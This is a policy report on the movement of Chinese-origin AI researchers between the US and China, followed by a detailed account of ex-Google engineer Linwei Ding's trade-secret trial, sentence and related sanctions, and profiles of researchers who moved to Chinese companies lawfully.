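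ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* interprets the change as growing American dependence on China. That's fair, but the share of US-educated researchers also rose between 2019 and 2022, while everyone else's share of researchers at US institutions fell from 42% to 25%. Chinese researchers therefore did not displace American ones in this sample.

The 2025 edition reports that the Chinese-educated share of researchers in the United States rose by another four points, which would bring it from 38% to about 42%. This is only an estimate, because the new edition gives different figures for 2022. It puts 46% of the 2022 sample in the United States and 27% in China, while the earlier edition had 42% and 28%. The US share of the sample therefore fell by either eight or twelve points between 2022 and 2025, depending on which 2022 figure is used.

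The United States does better among the top 2% of researchers than among the top 20%, the group that most of the tracker's figures describe. ITIF reports that 57% of the tracker's top 2% worked in the United States in 2022, down from 65% in 2019. Over the same period, the share of this group with a Chinese first degree rose from 10% to 26%, while the share with an American one fell from 35% to 28%.

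### Other counts

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) started from publication records instead of a conference. It made three lists of the top 100 AI authors at US institutions from 2010 to 2021, ranked by number of papers, by citations and by h-index, a measure that combines the two. Many people appeared on more than one list, which left 217 names. CSET looked up each person's background in CVs, LinkedIn profiles and similar sources.

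At least 152 of the 217 leading researchers, or 70%, were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China was the most common origin with 50, followed by India with 14, the United Kingdom with 10 and Taiwan with 9. China's share was therefore about 23%, well below the tracker's 38%.

The two results are compatible. Most of the people on CSET's lists were late in their careers or retired, and most of the foreigners among them had probably arrived before 2010. NeurIPS authors include many doctoral students and recent graduates. China's share is larger in this younger group, which fits the growth of its universities. CSET also defined "foreign-educated" broadly enough to include an American with a master's degree from Oxford, though it left out anyone whose background was unclear.

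The Economist did its own count of NeurIPS authors and found that half of those in 2025 had started their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. That is a little lower than Ma and Yang's 57%, but it confirms the direction and rough size of the change.

### Most of those who came have stayed

To see whether researchers were leaving, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in the original 2019 sample were working in late 2025. Of these, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

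Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of those at companies worked for one of seven large firms, such as Google, Meta and Nvidia. Many had moved from universities to industry in the meantime, so American companies gained people even though the group shrank slightly.

Thirteen departures in six years is a little over 2% a year, a low rate for a period that included the last years of the China Initiative, the pandemic, long visa delays and a boom in Chinese AI. It also matches the older pattern, in which about 90% of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate stayed long term. Departures of Chinese-origin researchers across all the sciences rose sharply in the same years, and the AI group seems to have been an exception.

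The follow-up covered only 100 people, though, so the true share who went to China could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Everyone in it was also already established in the United States by 2019. Chinese students who start a doctorate now face different visa rules and have better options at home. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas guessed that 70% of the AI researchers around them stay and 30% go back, according to a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished. One student's impression is weak evidence, but it concerns the generation that the follow-up leaves out.

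### Fewer are choosing to come

In 2019, 56% of the sampled researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities were at US institutions and 37% were at Chinese ones. The US share for 2022 works out at about 34%. By 2025, 69% of such researchers worked in China, so at most 31% could have been in the United States.

The Chinese-educated share of researchers at American institutions has risen even though the United States attracts a smaller fraction of the researchers China produces, because China now produces so many more of them. Chinese-origin researchers in the United States made up about 16% of the worldwide sample in both 2019 and 2022.

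Ma and Yang suggest two likely reasons why more people stay in China. Graduates can find good jobs in the Chinese AI industry, and US visa restrictions have made it harder to leave. Their data can't show how much each reason contributes. Sheehan emphasizes jobs. He told Nikkei Asia that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but that by 2025 there were many opportunities to do it in China.

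If jobs are the main reason, a more generous visa policy would gain the US only some of the researchers it now misses out on. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, said that work at the frontier was possible in China too. ByteDance, Ant Group and several other Chinese companies had booths at NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego to try to recruit Chinese graduates of American universities.

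### What the 30-to-1 ratio measures

In October 2026, newspapers reported that moves by Chinese AI researchers to the United States still outnumbered moves the other way by 30 to one. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), another New York Times reprint, says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, one person in China had made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reworded this as one researcher making "the reverse move from the United States to China". A reader could easily conclude that only one Chinese researcher goes home for every 30 who come.

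Ma and Yang put the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to US-origin researchers in China at 46 to one in 2022 and 30 to one in 2025. Both figures compare the number of people living abroad at one moment and don't count moves during a year.

The ratio leaves out Chinese researchers who have returned to China. Someone who studied at Peking University, took a doctorate at Stanford and now works in Beijing counts as Chinese-origin because of their first degree, so they are neither a Chinese-origin researcher in the United States nor a US-origin researcher in China. Thousands of people could go back without raising the "one". This would lower the "30", but so would a fall in new arrivals.

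The ratio also depends on a very small number of US-origin researchers in China. If about 42% of the researchers in the United States were of Chinese origin, the 2025 sample included roughly 1,400 of them, and therefore fewer than 50 US-origin researchers in China. Some of those may be Chinese citizens who returned home after attending university in America, since the tracker would count them as American. In a sample the size of the 2019 one, a ratio of 46 to one would depend on only two or three US-origin researchers in China. The drop from 46 to 30 is therefore weak evidence of any change.

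Ma and Yang's "net gain" figures for 2025, a gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a loss of 1,729 for China, also need careful reading. They match the difference between how many people in the sample work in each country and how many earned their first degree there, so they cover moves made over whole careers, some of them decades ago.

Although it covers only 100 people, the follow-up is better evidence than the ratio about whether America is losing the Chinese researchers it already has.

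### Visas and hiring rules

The US began tightening its visa policy towards Chinese researchers well before 2025. From 2018, the first Trump administration introduced or proposed limits on student visas, and discussed banning Chinese students altogether. A proclamation in 2020 barred some graduate students and researchers with links to China's military. Visa renewals could take so long that students didn't know whether they could finish their degrees.

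Obstacles like these affect decisions to leave. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, published in January 2025, found that 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates in the United States reported immigration difficulties, compared with 12% of those in other countries. More than half of those who had left the United States said immigration problems played a part in their decision. Non-citizens, the group facing these problems, earned 59% of AI-related doctorates at US universities in 2022.

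Several measures since 2025 have added to the difficulty:

- The $100,000 charge on H-1B petitions came in September 2025, and in 2026 the administration proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas.
- The government began revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to the Chinese government.
- Chinese researchers are wary of travelling abroad in case US officials don't let them back in, according to Metz and Tan, in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, a New York Times article from November 2025.

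A frontier lab can pay a six-figure fee to hire a researcher. The Council of Economic Advisers put labour at 29–49% of the total cost of training frontier models, so these companies already spend heavily on staff. A university department or a small start-up is much less able to pay. The fee may therefore do more to change where foreign researchers work than to keep them out of the leading labs, although those labs also recruit from the universities that would lose researchers.

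A green card would free a researcher from most of these worries. But CSET reported in 2023 that Chinese AI professionals with advanced degrees had to wait about four years for one, and that people in the queue can't easily change jobs or accept a promotion. The wait also affects security, because export law treats researchers as foreign persons until they have the card, so a slow queue means their employers must keep them away from controlled technology for longer.

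The tracker can't yet show the effects of the measures taken since 2025, because researchers wrote their NeurIPS 2025 papers before the H-1B charge existed, and many had decided to study or work in America years earlier. Ma wants the government to withdraw the 2020 proclamation, and ITIF has proposed a special H-1B category for foreign AI researchers, but current policy is becoming more restrictive.

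Over the past two years, China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants to foreigners. So far, it has been much better at keeping its own graduates than at attracting graduates from other countries.

### How much the United States would lose

In the tracker's 2022 sample of the world's top AI researchers, 42% worked at US institutions, and 38% of those came from China. As a rough estimate, then, about 16% of the world's top AI researchers were of Chinese origin and worked in the United States. The country would lose that share if all of them left.

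If a third of them moved to China, the US share would fall from 42% to about 37%, and China's would rise from 28% to about 33%. The two shares would be equal if about 44% of the group moved. If all of them moved, the United States would have 26% and China 44%.

The same calculation for 2025 starts from a less certain figure, the estimate that 42% of researchers at US institutions are of Chinese origin. It also uses the exact workplace shares from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, 34.2% for the United States and 40.6% for China.

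| Chinese-origin researchers in the US who move to China | US share, 2022 | China's share, 2022 | US share, 2025 | China's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 28% | 34% | 41% |
| A tenth | 40% | 30% | 33% | 42% |
| A third | 37% | 33% | 29% | 45% |
| All | 26% | 44% | 20% | 55% |

Sheehan and Zhuang observed a tenth of these researchers leave over six years. Departures at that rate would have a small effect, even without any new arrivals. Only a much larger departure than any on record would change the balance dramatically.

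A mass departure would probably happen only if a policy pushed people out, and the result would depend on the policy. If the government barred Chinese nationals from frontier labs, naturalised Americans could stay. If half of the Chinese-origin group were US citizens, the ban would put at most 8 points at risk instead of 16, but nobody has published the real proportion. Green-card holders would be barred from the labs but could still live in the country, and many would presumably take other American jobs. The national head count would then hardly change, but the labs would lose people who had been doing their most important work.

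Others might go to Canada, Britain or Singapore. The United States would lose just as much, but China would gain nothing directly. In the 2022 example, if a third of the group left for countries other than China, the US share would be 37% and China's would be 28%. An American policymaker who cares mainly about the lead over China should find that much less alarming than if they all went to China.

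Some of the loss would be temporary if American employers could hire replacements. In 2022 a quarter of the top researchers in the country came from places other than China and the United States, so there are other people to recruit. Training new researchers at home is slow because a doctorate takes years. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, between 2015 and 2022 advertised AI software jobs in the United States grew by almost 32% a year, while relevant doctorates grew by about 3%. Those job adverts cover far more than elite research, so their growth doesn't measure how hard it would be to replace a frontier lab's staff.

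Labs can lose people even without a ban. A Chinese researcher left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly described China as a serious security threat. The United States didn't lose him, since he only changed American employers.

### What the head counts leave out

The estimate weights all NeurIPS authors equally and relies on the conference being representative of AI research. Both assumptions are weakest for frontier labs, which keep much of their best work secret. A lab that stops publishing its methods disappears from the tracker, however many top researchers it employs. Google ranked first among institutions in the 2022 edition and Peking University ranked first in 2025, but some of that change may reflect what companies are willing to publish.

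Counts from inside the labs are scarce and inconsistent. Metz and Tan reported that seven of the 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named as joining Meta's Superintelligence Lab when he announced it in June 2025 were born in China, but that is a small, hand-picked group. The Economist found that only 15% of the people credited on GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, had a degree from a Chinese university. This figure appears in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Washington Post article by Ma.

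If 15% is closer to normal for a frontier lab, the tracker greatly overstates how many people such a lab would lose. But the 15% leaves out Chinese nationals who earned all their degrees in America, and it doesn't account for seniority. Losing 15% of its staff could put a lab in serious trouble if those people ran its training team, but might have little effect if they were spread across routine jobs.

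Computing power also affects how much a departing researcher is worth to China. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a major American advantage in the advanced chips that train and run AI systems. Someone who moves from California to Beijing may have fewer chips for experiments, and so may achieve less than they would have in America. Their old employer keeps its chips and can give them to another researcher. This is one reason China's lead in the 2025 head count hasn't produced a lead in models. American labs still release the most advanced models, with Chinese open-weight models close behind.

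The biggest problem with counting heads is probably that researchers contribute such different amounts. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and took his doctorate in Hong Kong. He co-invented residual networks, a design that helps very deep neural networks learn and is now part of almost every generative model. The paper that introduced them is the most cited of the century, by Nature's count. He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind. The tracker would count him the same as a student with one accepted paper. He and his co-authors wrote the residual networks paper at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, so in this case the United States gained a researcher and his know-how from China.

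The ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up who went back to China were also unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading positions at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. Losing 10% of the people could therefore have meant losing more than 10% of the value, and one successful founder could matter more to China than dozens of ordinary hires.

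DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models surprised American investors in early 2025. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, a June 2026 study by Johnston and Zegart for the Hoover Institution, examined the 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers. The 80 who had ever had a US affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China.

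Among the 271 DeepSeek authors whose affiliations are known, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, so more than half had apparently never worked or studied abroad. The study therefore shows that DeepSeek would still have had capable staff if every Chinese researcher in America had stayed there. It can't show how likely US-trained researchers are to return to China, because it starts from people who worked on a Chinese company's papers.

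This also weakens ITIF's claim that the contest for talent is largely zero-sum, with one fewer researcher for China whenever America attracts one. The count is right, but China now trains so many researchers that losing one more may not hurt it much. The United States, which granted 13% of the first degrees in the 2025 sample, has more to lose from each researcher who doesn't come.

Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know what percentage of Chinese researchers are spying, but that they do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and he finds it hard to imagine thefts on that scale. This is a persuasive argument against excluding all of them, but nobody has measured the value of their research and the damage from theft in the same units. A quarter of the researchers do not necessarily produce a quarter of the value, and one stolen training method might be worth more than years of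 ordinary work.

His argument also concerns the whole group, while most practical decisions are about particular jobs. Removing every Chinese-origin researcher would do enormous damage to American AI on any of these counts. But a lab might lose almost nothing by keeping a few dozen people away from the servers that hold its model weights, if their work doesn't require access.

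## The prosecution of Google engineer Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, a job that required access to some of the company's most valuable AI secrets. From May 2022 to spring 2023, he copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while joining one Chinese start-up and then planning his own. A jury convicted him of trade secret theft and economic espionage. The judge upheld the theft convictions but overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. His is the best-documented case of a Chinese national taking AI secrets from an American company.

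### What Ding took

Ding was born in China, went to college in Dalian and moved to California at 23, according to a report on his trial in the news magazine The Wire China. He earned a master's degree there, worked for two American chip companies and joined Google in May 2019. A year later he was close to getting a green card, and he had one by the time of his trial. A rule that barred only foreign persons from Google's secrets would not have applied to him once he had the card.

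Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together as if they were one machine. The files Ding took were mostly about how Google achieves this. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the alleged trade secrets into seven categories:

- three on Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), including its internal specifications, the machines built around it and the software that manages it
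- two on machines and software for graphics processing units (GPUs), the AI chips that Google buys from another company
- two on a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and on its software

None of the categories covered model weights or training methods. Someone with all the files would have a detailed account of the computers Google uses to train Gemini, its language model, but not the model itself.

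Reports of how much Ding took vary because they count different things. He copied 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of those documents, totaling 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets.

### How Google missed it

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to his own account. A Google security engineer testified that this method removed labels that Google's monitoring software partly relied on, such as a document's author and the folder it came from. The uploads were also a tiny part of what Google had to watch, since its software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day.

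Google had limited access to the files to employees whose work involved them, but Ding was one of those employees. He had taken extensive notes on his work since his first day, and his lawyers later cited this habit to argue that the copying was innocent.

Ding also hid his trips to China. While he was in Beijing in December 2023, an intern scanned Ding's badge at his California office on three days. Google's system for spotting employees whose badge and computer were in different places failed to flag him. The intern told the court that Ding had not explained the real purpose of his trip, and that colleagues often scanned badges for each other after Google tightened its office attendance rules.

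That month, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, some of which contained information about other employees. They suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit his colleagues. When an investigator called him on 8 December, Ding said that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and that he had no other job. He signed a statement saying he had deleted all his copies, and the investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads.

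Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access within about an hour, searched his activity records and found the year of copying. He had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. Google went to the FBI on 5 January, and agents searched his house the next day.

Google's monitoring detected a small upload near the end of the theft but missed everything before it, so *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, by The Next Web, is only partly right to credit the company with detecting the theft. Without the tip, Ding would probably have left the country with the files. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats had been "horrific".

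### Two Chinese start-ups

Ding began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. Over the next two years the recruiter introduced him to six companies, with little success. One company thought he had too little experience developing GPUs. Another thought Google's systems were so specific to Google that an engineer from there might adapt badly to working elsewhere.

The recruiter then introduced him to Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology (Rongshu), a data-security start-up whose investors included Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. Ding spoke to Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, in May 2022, and made his first uploads on 21 May. In June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. He accepted without telling Google.

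That August, Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether confidentiality rules applied to it. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was no longer confidential once they had left the job. Many engineers understand the difference between stealing and changing jobs in roughly this way, but it was a poor defence for Ding, who still worked at Google and was also copying the documents. His answer also oversimplified the law, which can cover memorised secrets.

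Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time, and he and Yuan began planning a supercomputer that could train a similar model. They called the project Zhisuan, or "smart computing", and tried to raise $5–8 million. Three prominent Chinese investment firms turned them down, including Sinovation Ventures, which wanted more detail on how the technology would work.

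Prosecutors told the jury that potential investors' requests for technical details encouraged the theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. They argued that Ding uploaded more Google documents when he received such requests. If they were right, an investor could have increased Google's losses by asking ordinary questions about a business plan.

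Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and developed Zhisuan as his own company. In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme founded by Lu Qi, who once ran Microsoft's search engine. It invests $300,000 in each company it accepts, for a 7% stake. Prosecutors said that Ding sent MiraclePlus a video presenting Google's technology as his own. They also said he listed as a reference a Google vice-president he had never met, with an email address that Ding controlled.

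MiraclePlus accepted him, and that autumn he looked for customers and partners. Several belonged to the Chinese state:

- Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, offered to invest 10 million yuan if Lu also took part.
- Ding met officials at a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing.
- His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer company, and a government think tank.

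On 24 November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A company document from the same week mentioned Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

### The talent programme

In December 2023 Ding applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's Xuhui district. He wrote that his product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" equal to the best abroad.

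The indictment describes Chinese talent programmes as a way to get people to bring knowledge and research to China, and the FBI has warned that they encourage theft. An engineer who has valuable knowledge and wants to return to China might well be tempted by such an offer.

But the programme probably did not tempt Ding to start copying. He applied about seven months after the last upload in the charges, and long after Rongshu had offered him a job. The indictment says that he applied, but does not allege that he was accepted or received any money. Because people who apply for government support tend to say that their work will help the country, the application is better evidence of what he thought Shanghai officials wanted to hear than of why he took the files.

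The order of events later became the central issue in the espionage case.

| Period | What Ding did with Google's files | What he was doing in China |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2022 | Uploaded nearly 600 documents | Talked to Rongshu and accepted a job |
| August 2022 to early May 2023 | Made further uploads from time to time | Sought investors with Yuan without success, then left Rongshu |
| Late May to August 2023 | No uploads in the charges | Applied and gained entry to MiraclePlus |
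| September to November 2023 | No uploads in the charges | Looked for state-owned customers and investors |
| December 2023 | Downloaded the earlier files to his own laptop and uploaded 66 more | Applied to the talent programme |

### From four counts to fourteen

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024, as Tucker reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). In February 2025 they increased this to seven counts of theft and added seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each of seven categories of files. The espionage counts covered the same files as the theft counts but added an alleged link to a foreign government.

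Ding's lawyers asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria replied that the law doesn't require this, Courthouse News reported. The same year, he ruled that prosecutors had enough evidence of intent to go to trial. This evidence included a company memo about working with Chinese public universities and local governments, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. But at a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

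At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors told the jury that Ding's crime was taking Google's technology, building a business on it and offering to help a foreign government build the same thing. They said it was no crime to start a business in China or to want China to succeed. Their expert witnesses testified that the files would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

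The defence said Ding had taken notes for his own use and that the documents were not valuable enough to be trade secrets. One of his lawyers told jurors that Ding might have been a bad employee, but that this was not a crime. The defence's expert thought it very implausible that anyone could reproduce Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after less than three hours of deliberation. In a statement released by the Justice Department, an FBI official then said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". That claim went further than the charges, which did not require prosecutors to prove that China's government had asked for anything.

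The defence then sought a new trial, arguing in one motion that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Chhabria rejected this claim in June 2026.

### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

A judge can overturn a guilty verdict if no rational jury could have reached it on the evidence. Chhabria considered the theft counts first and upheld them on 29 June, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

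The dates made the espionage counts harder for prosecutors to defend. A defendant must have the required intent when committing the crime. Ding made the charged uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but his known dealings with state-owned companies and officials began in September 2023. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to conclude what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

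Prosecutors tried two ways around this problem. They first argued that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies from the start, so his later meetings carried out that plan. But nothing clearly showed such a plan in 2022, when he was joining a private start-up with private investors.

Prosecutors also relied on Ding's download of the files from his personal account to his own laptop in December 2023. By then he had met officials and was applying for the talent programme. Prosecutors said the uploads and the download were one continuing crime. Chhabria thought the theft was complete once Ding had uploaded the files, and said prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was also theft. Ding's lawyer agreed that a few sentences at the trial could have fixed this.

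On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, only partly because of dates. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes a passage in which the judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The judge wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

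The point about money is more open to argument than the one about dates, because the law covers a thief who knows that a foreign government will benefit, even if that isn't the thief's aim. A person who sells a supercomputer to a state-owned company expects to profit, but also knows that the company will get a supercomputer. If Ding had first copied the files in November 2023, after meeting Lingang Group, prosecutors would have had a much stronger case.

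*United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, a commentary by the defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), notes that a defendant's ineptitude can also undermine proof of intent. Ding's plans changed several times in 18 months, so it was hard to show that he had always had the same customer in mind. A more organised thief might have left clearer evidence of a plan, or hidden the plan better.

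The acquittal doesn't prove that the Chinese government had no part in the theft, but if officials had been directing Ding, some trace of it would probably have appeared in the unusually full record. That record included his messages to colleagues, a recruiter and investors, and the FBI had searched his house and seized his devices. The evidence shows an engineer trying to get rich, who went to state-owned companies because they had money and wanted what he was selling. China's policies can therefore reward a theft that no official ordered, and the employer loses the same files as if one had.

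### What happened to the files

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the trade secrets to anyone, or opened them after uploading them to his account. The judge found that he never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone in China has built anything from the files.

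Some information may still have reached people there. According to activity records, a MiraclePlus executive opened the demonstration video that prosecutors said showed Google's technology. Ding also spent months discussing computing systems with Yuan and potential investors, and nobody can establish exactly what he told them. The FBI seized his devices and searched his accounts, but a copy could still exist elsewhere.

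Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee, and could not have designed a competitor to Google's chips. A large Chinese chip company might have learned a great deal from the same files, such as which designs to copy and which problems to expect. Ding's failure as a founder is therefore weak evidence of what a better-equipped buyer could have done with them.

The case is worrying mainly because one mid-level engineer could take so much. Ding needed no hacking skills or help from a spy agency, and he kept going for about a year despite Google's large security team. But he did this in 2022 and 2023, and his method happened to exploit a gap in the company's monitoring. The method did not depend on his being Chinese. His ties to China mattered for what he hoped to do with the files, because they gave him a recruiter, a job offer, investors and a market.

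### The sentence

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Business Today (2026) gives the same prison term but puts the fine at $25,000.

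Federal sentences for theft depend heavily on the financial loss, and courts can consider the loss a thief intended as well as the actual loss. Prosecutors argued that Ding intended to cause Google a loss. His lawyers replied that Google had lost nothing and that nobody could show he intended it to. They asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, but the sentence was well above that.

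Other engineers have received longer sentences for taking secrets.

| Defendant | What he took | Theft counts | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Chinese national | Google's AI chip and data-centre designs | Seven, after a trial | One year minus one day |
| Anthony Levandowski, former Uber executive | Google's self-driving car technology | One, after a guilty plea | 18 months |
| Chenguang Gong, dual US-Chinese citizen | Missile-detection technology made for the US government | One, after a guilty plea | 46 months |

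The figures for Levandowski come from the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, and those for Gong come from another department statement. Levandowski also had to pay about $756,000 in restitution, roughly four times as much as Ding. Gong transferred more than 3,600 files, about three times as many as Ding, from a company that developed military technology.

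Three cases are too few to show a pattern, and the judges were considering different losses and secrets. But Ding's sentence was light for a case that officials had presented as a major threat to national security. A year in prison might not do much to deter an engineer tempted by a large pay-off. Ding could also lose his green card because of the conviction, a penalty that a US citizen would not face.

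### Sanctions and the appeal

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding. One was Zhisuan, and the others were an investment management company and three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed funding in return for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

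The government imposed the sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the government first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies. The act applies to foreign people and companies that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets, and to those that give significant support to it. The theft must also pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023).

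Unlike the espionage statute, this law doesn't require that a foreign government benefit. The president also names the offenders in a report to Congress, so the government doesn't have to convince a jury. The government could therefore still treat the theft as a national-security threat and punish the companies connected to Ding, two months after a judge found no proof that he meant to benefit the Chinese state.

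According to the entry for one of the MiraclePlus funds, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), the order blocks the fund's property, forbids all transactions with it except importing goods, and restricts loans from American banks. For a fund that invests in technology companies, losing access to American partners and banks could hurt it much more than losing its stake in Zhisuan.

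The choice of targets is a little odd. Rongshu, which employed Ding while he was copying the files, is not among the five. MiraclePlus accepted him after the uploads in the charges had ended, and prosecutors had told the jury that he deceived MiraclePlus to get in. The government may have evidence about MiraclePlus that never came up at Ding's trial. If it doesn't, Chinese investors can take the sanctions as a warning to check where a founder's technology came from, even when the founder lies to them.

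China's government strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing his conviction when the US announced the sanctions. Prosecutors can also appeal the espionage acquittal, but would have to persuade the appeals court that a rational jury could have found the necessary intent.

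## Researchers who took their knowledge to Chinese companies lawfully

Linwei Ding committed a crime by copying Google's files. If he had resigned, taken nothing and used his general experience to start the same company in Beijing, prosecutors would probably have had no case. Several researchers far more accomplished than Ding have moved from American universities and labs to Chinese companies, and there is no public evidence that any of those described here took files or broke an agreement. Their new employers may still have gained more from them than anyone in China gained from Ding.

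### Yang Zhilin and Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin finished his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He was a lead author of two well-known papers from 2019. Transformer-XL helped language models use much longer passages of text, and XLNet introduced a new way to pre-train them. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China. By late 2025 it had raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups were building on its Kimi models, according to Sheehan and Zhuang.

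Kimi first became popular because it could handle very long documents, so Yang's doctoral work is plausibly linked to his product. But he and his co-authors had published that work, so any company could read it. Carnegie Mellon gave him research training, experienced collaborators and a reputation that must have helped with investors. None of this was secret, and nobody can say how much of it he would have acquired if he had stayed at Tsinghua.

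### From Google to ByteDance

Wu Yonghui knew much more about Google's unpublished work. He spent 17 years at the company and was the lead author of the 2016 paper on the neural network behind Google Translate. Osawa and Victor reported in *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies* that he later became a vice-president and one of the main researchers in charge of the Gemini models.

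In February 2025 Wu joined ByteDance to run basic research at Seed, the team that develops its models. He took over management of several technical leaders, oversees infrastructure and algorithm design, and reports to the chief executive, according to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025).

ByteDance released its Doubao 1.6 model four months after Wu arrived, but the company already had a large team and earlier models, so the release is little evidence of his contribution. His experience probably matters more in decisions that outsiders never see, such as which experiments to cancel and how to divide computing power between teams. Someone who helped run Gemini could make those decisions better without revealing any particular secret.

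Tech Buzz China's profile *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (June 2026) lists Wu's base as San Jose, California. If that's right, ByteDance benefited from his experience without his having to leave California, and a count of researchers moving to China would miss him.

### From OpenAI to Tencent

Yao Shunyu did much of his best-known work before he joined OpenAI in 2024. He proposed ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching the web, and Tree of Thoughts, in which it explores several lines of reasoning. He also worked on SWE-bench, a test of how well models fix real software bugs. All three were public. At OpenAI he helped launch Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and Deep Research, which searches for information and writes reports. OpenAI has published much less about how it trained these two systems.

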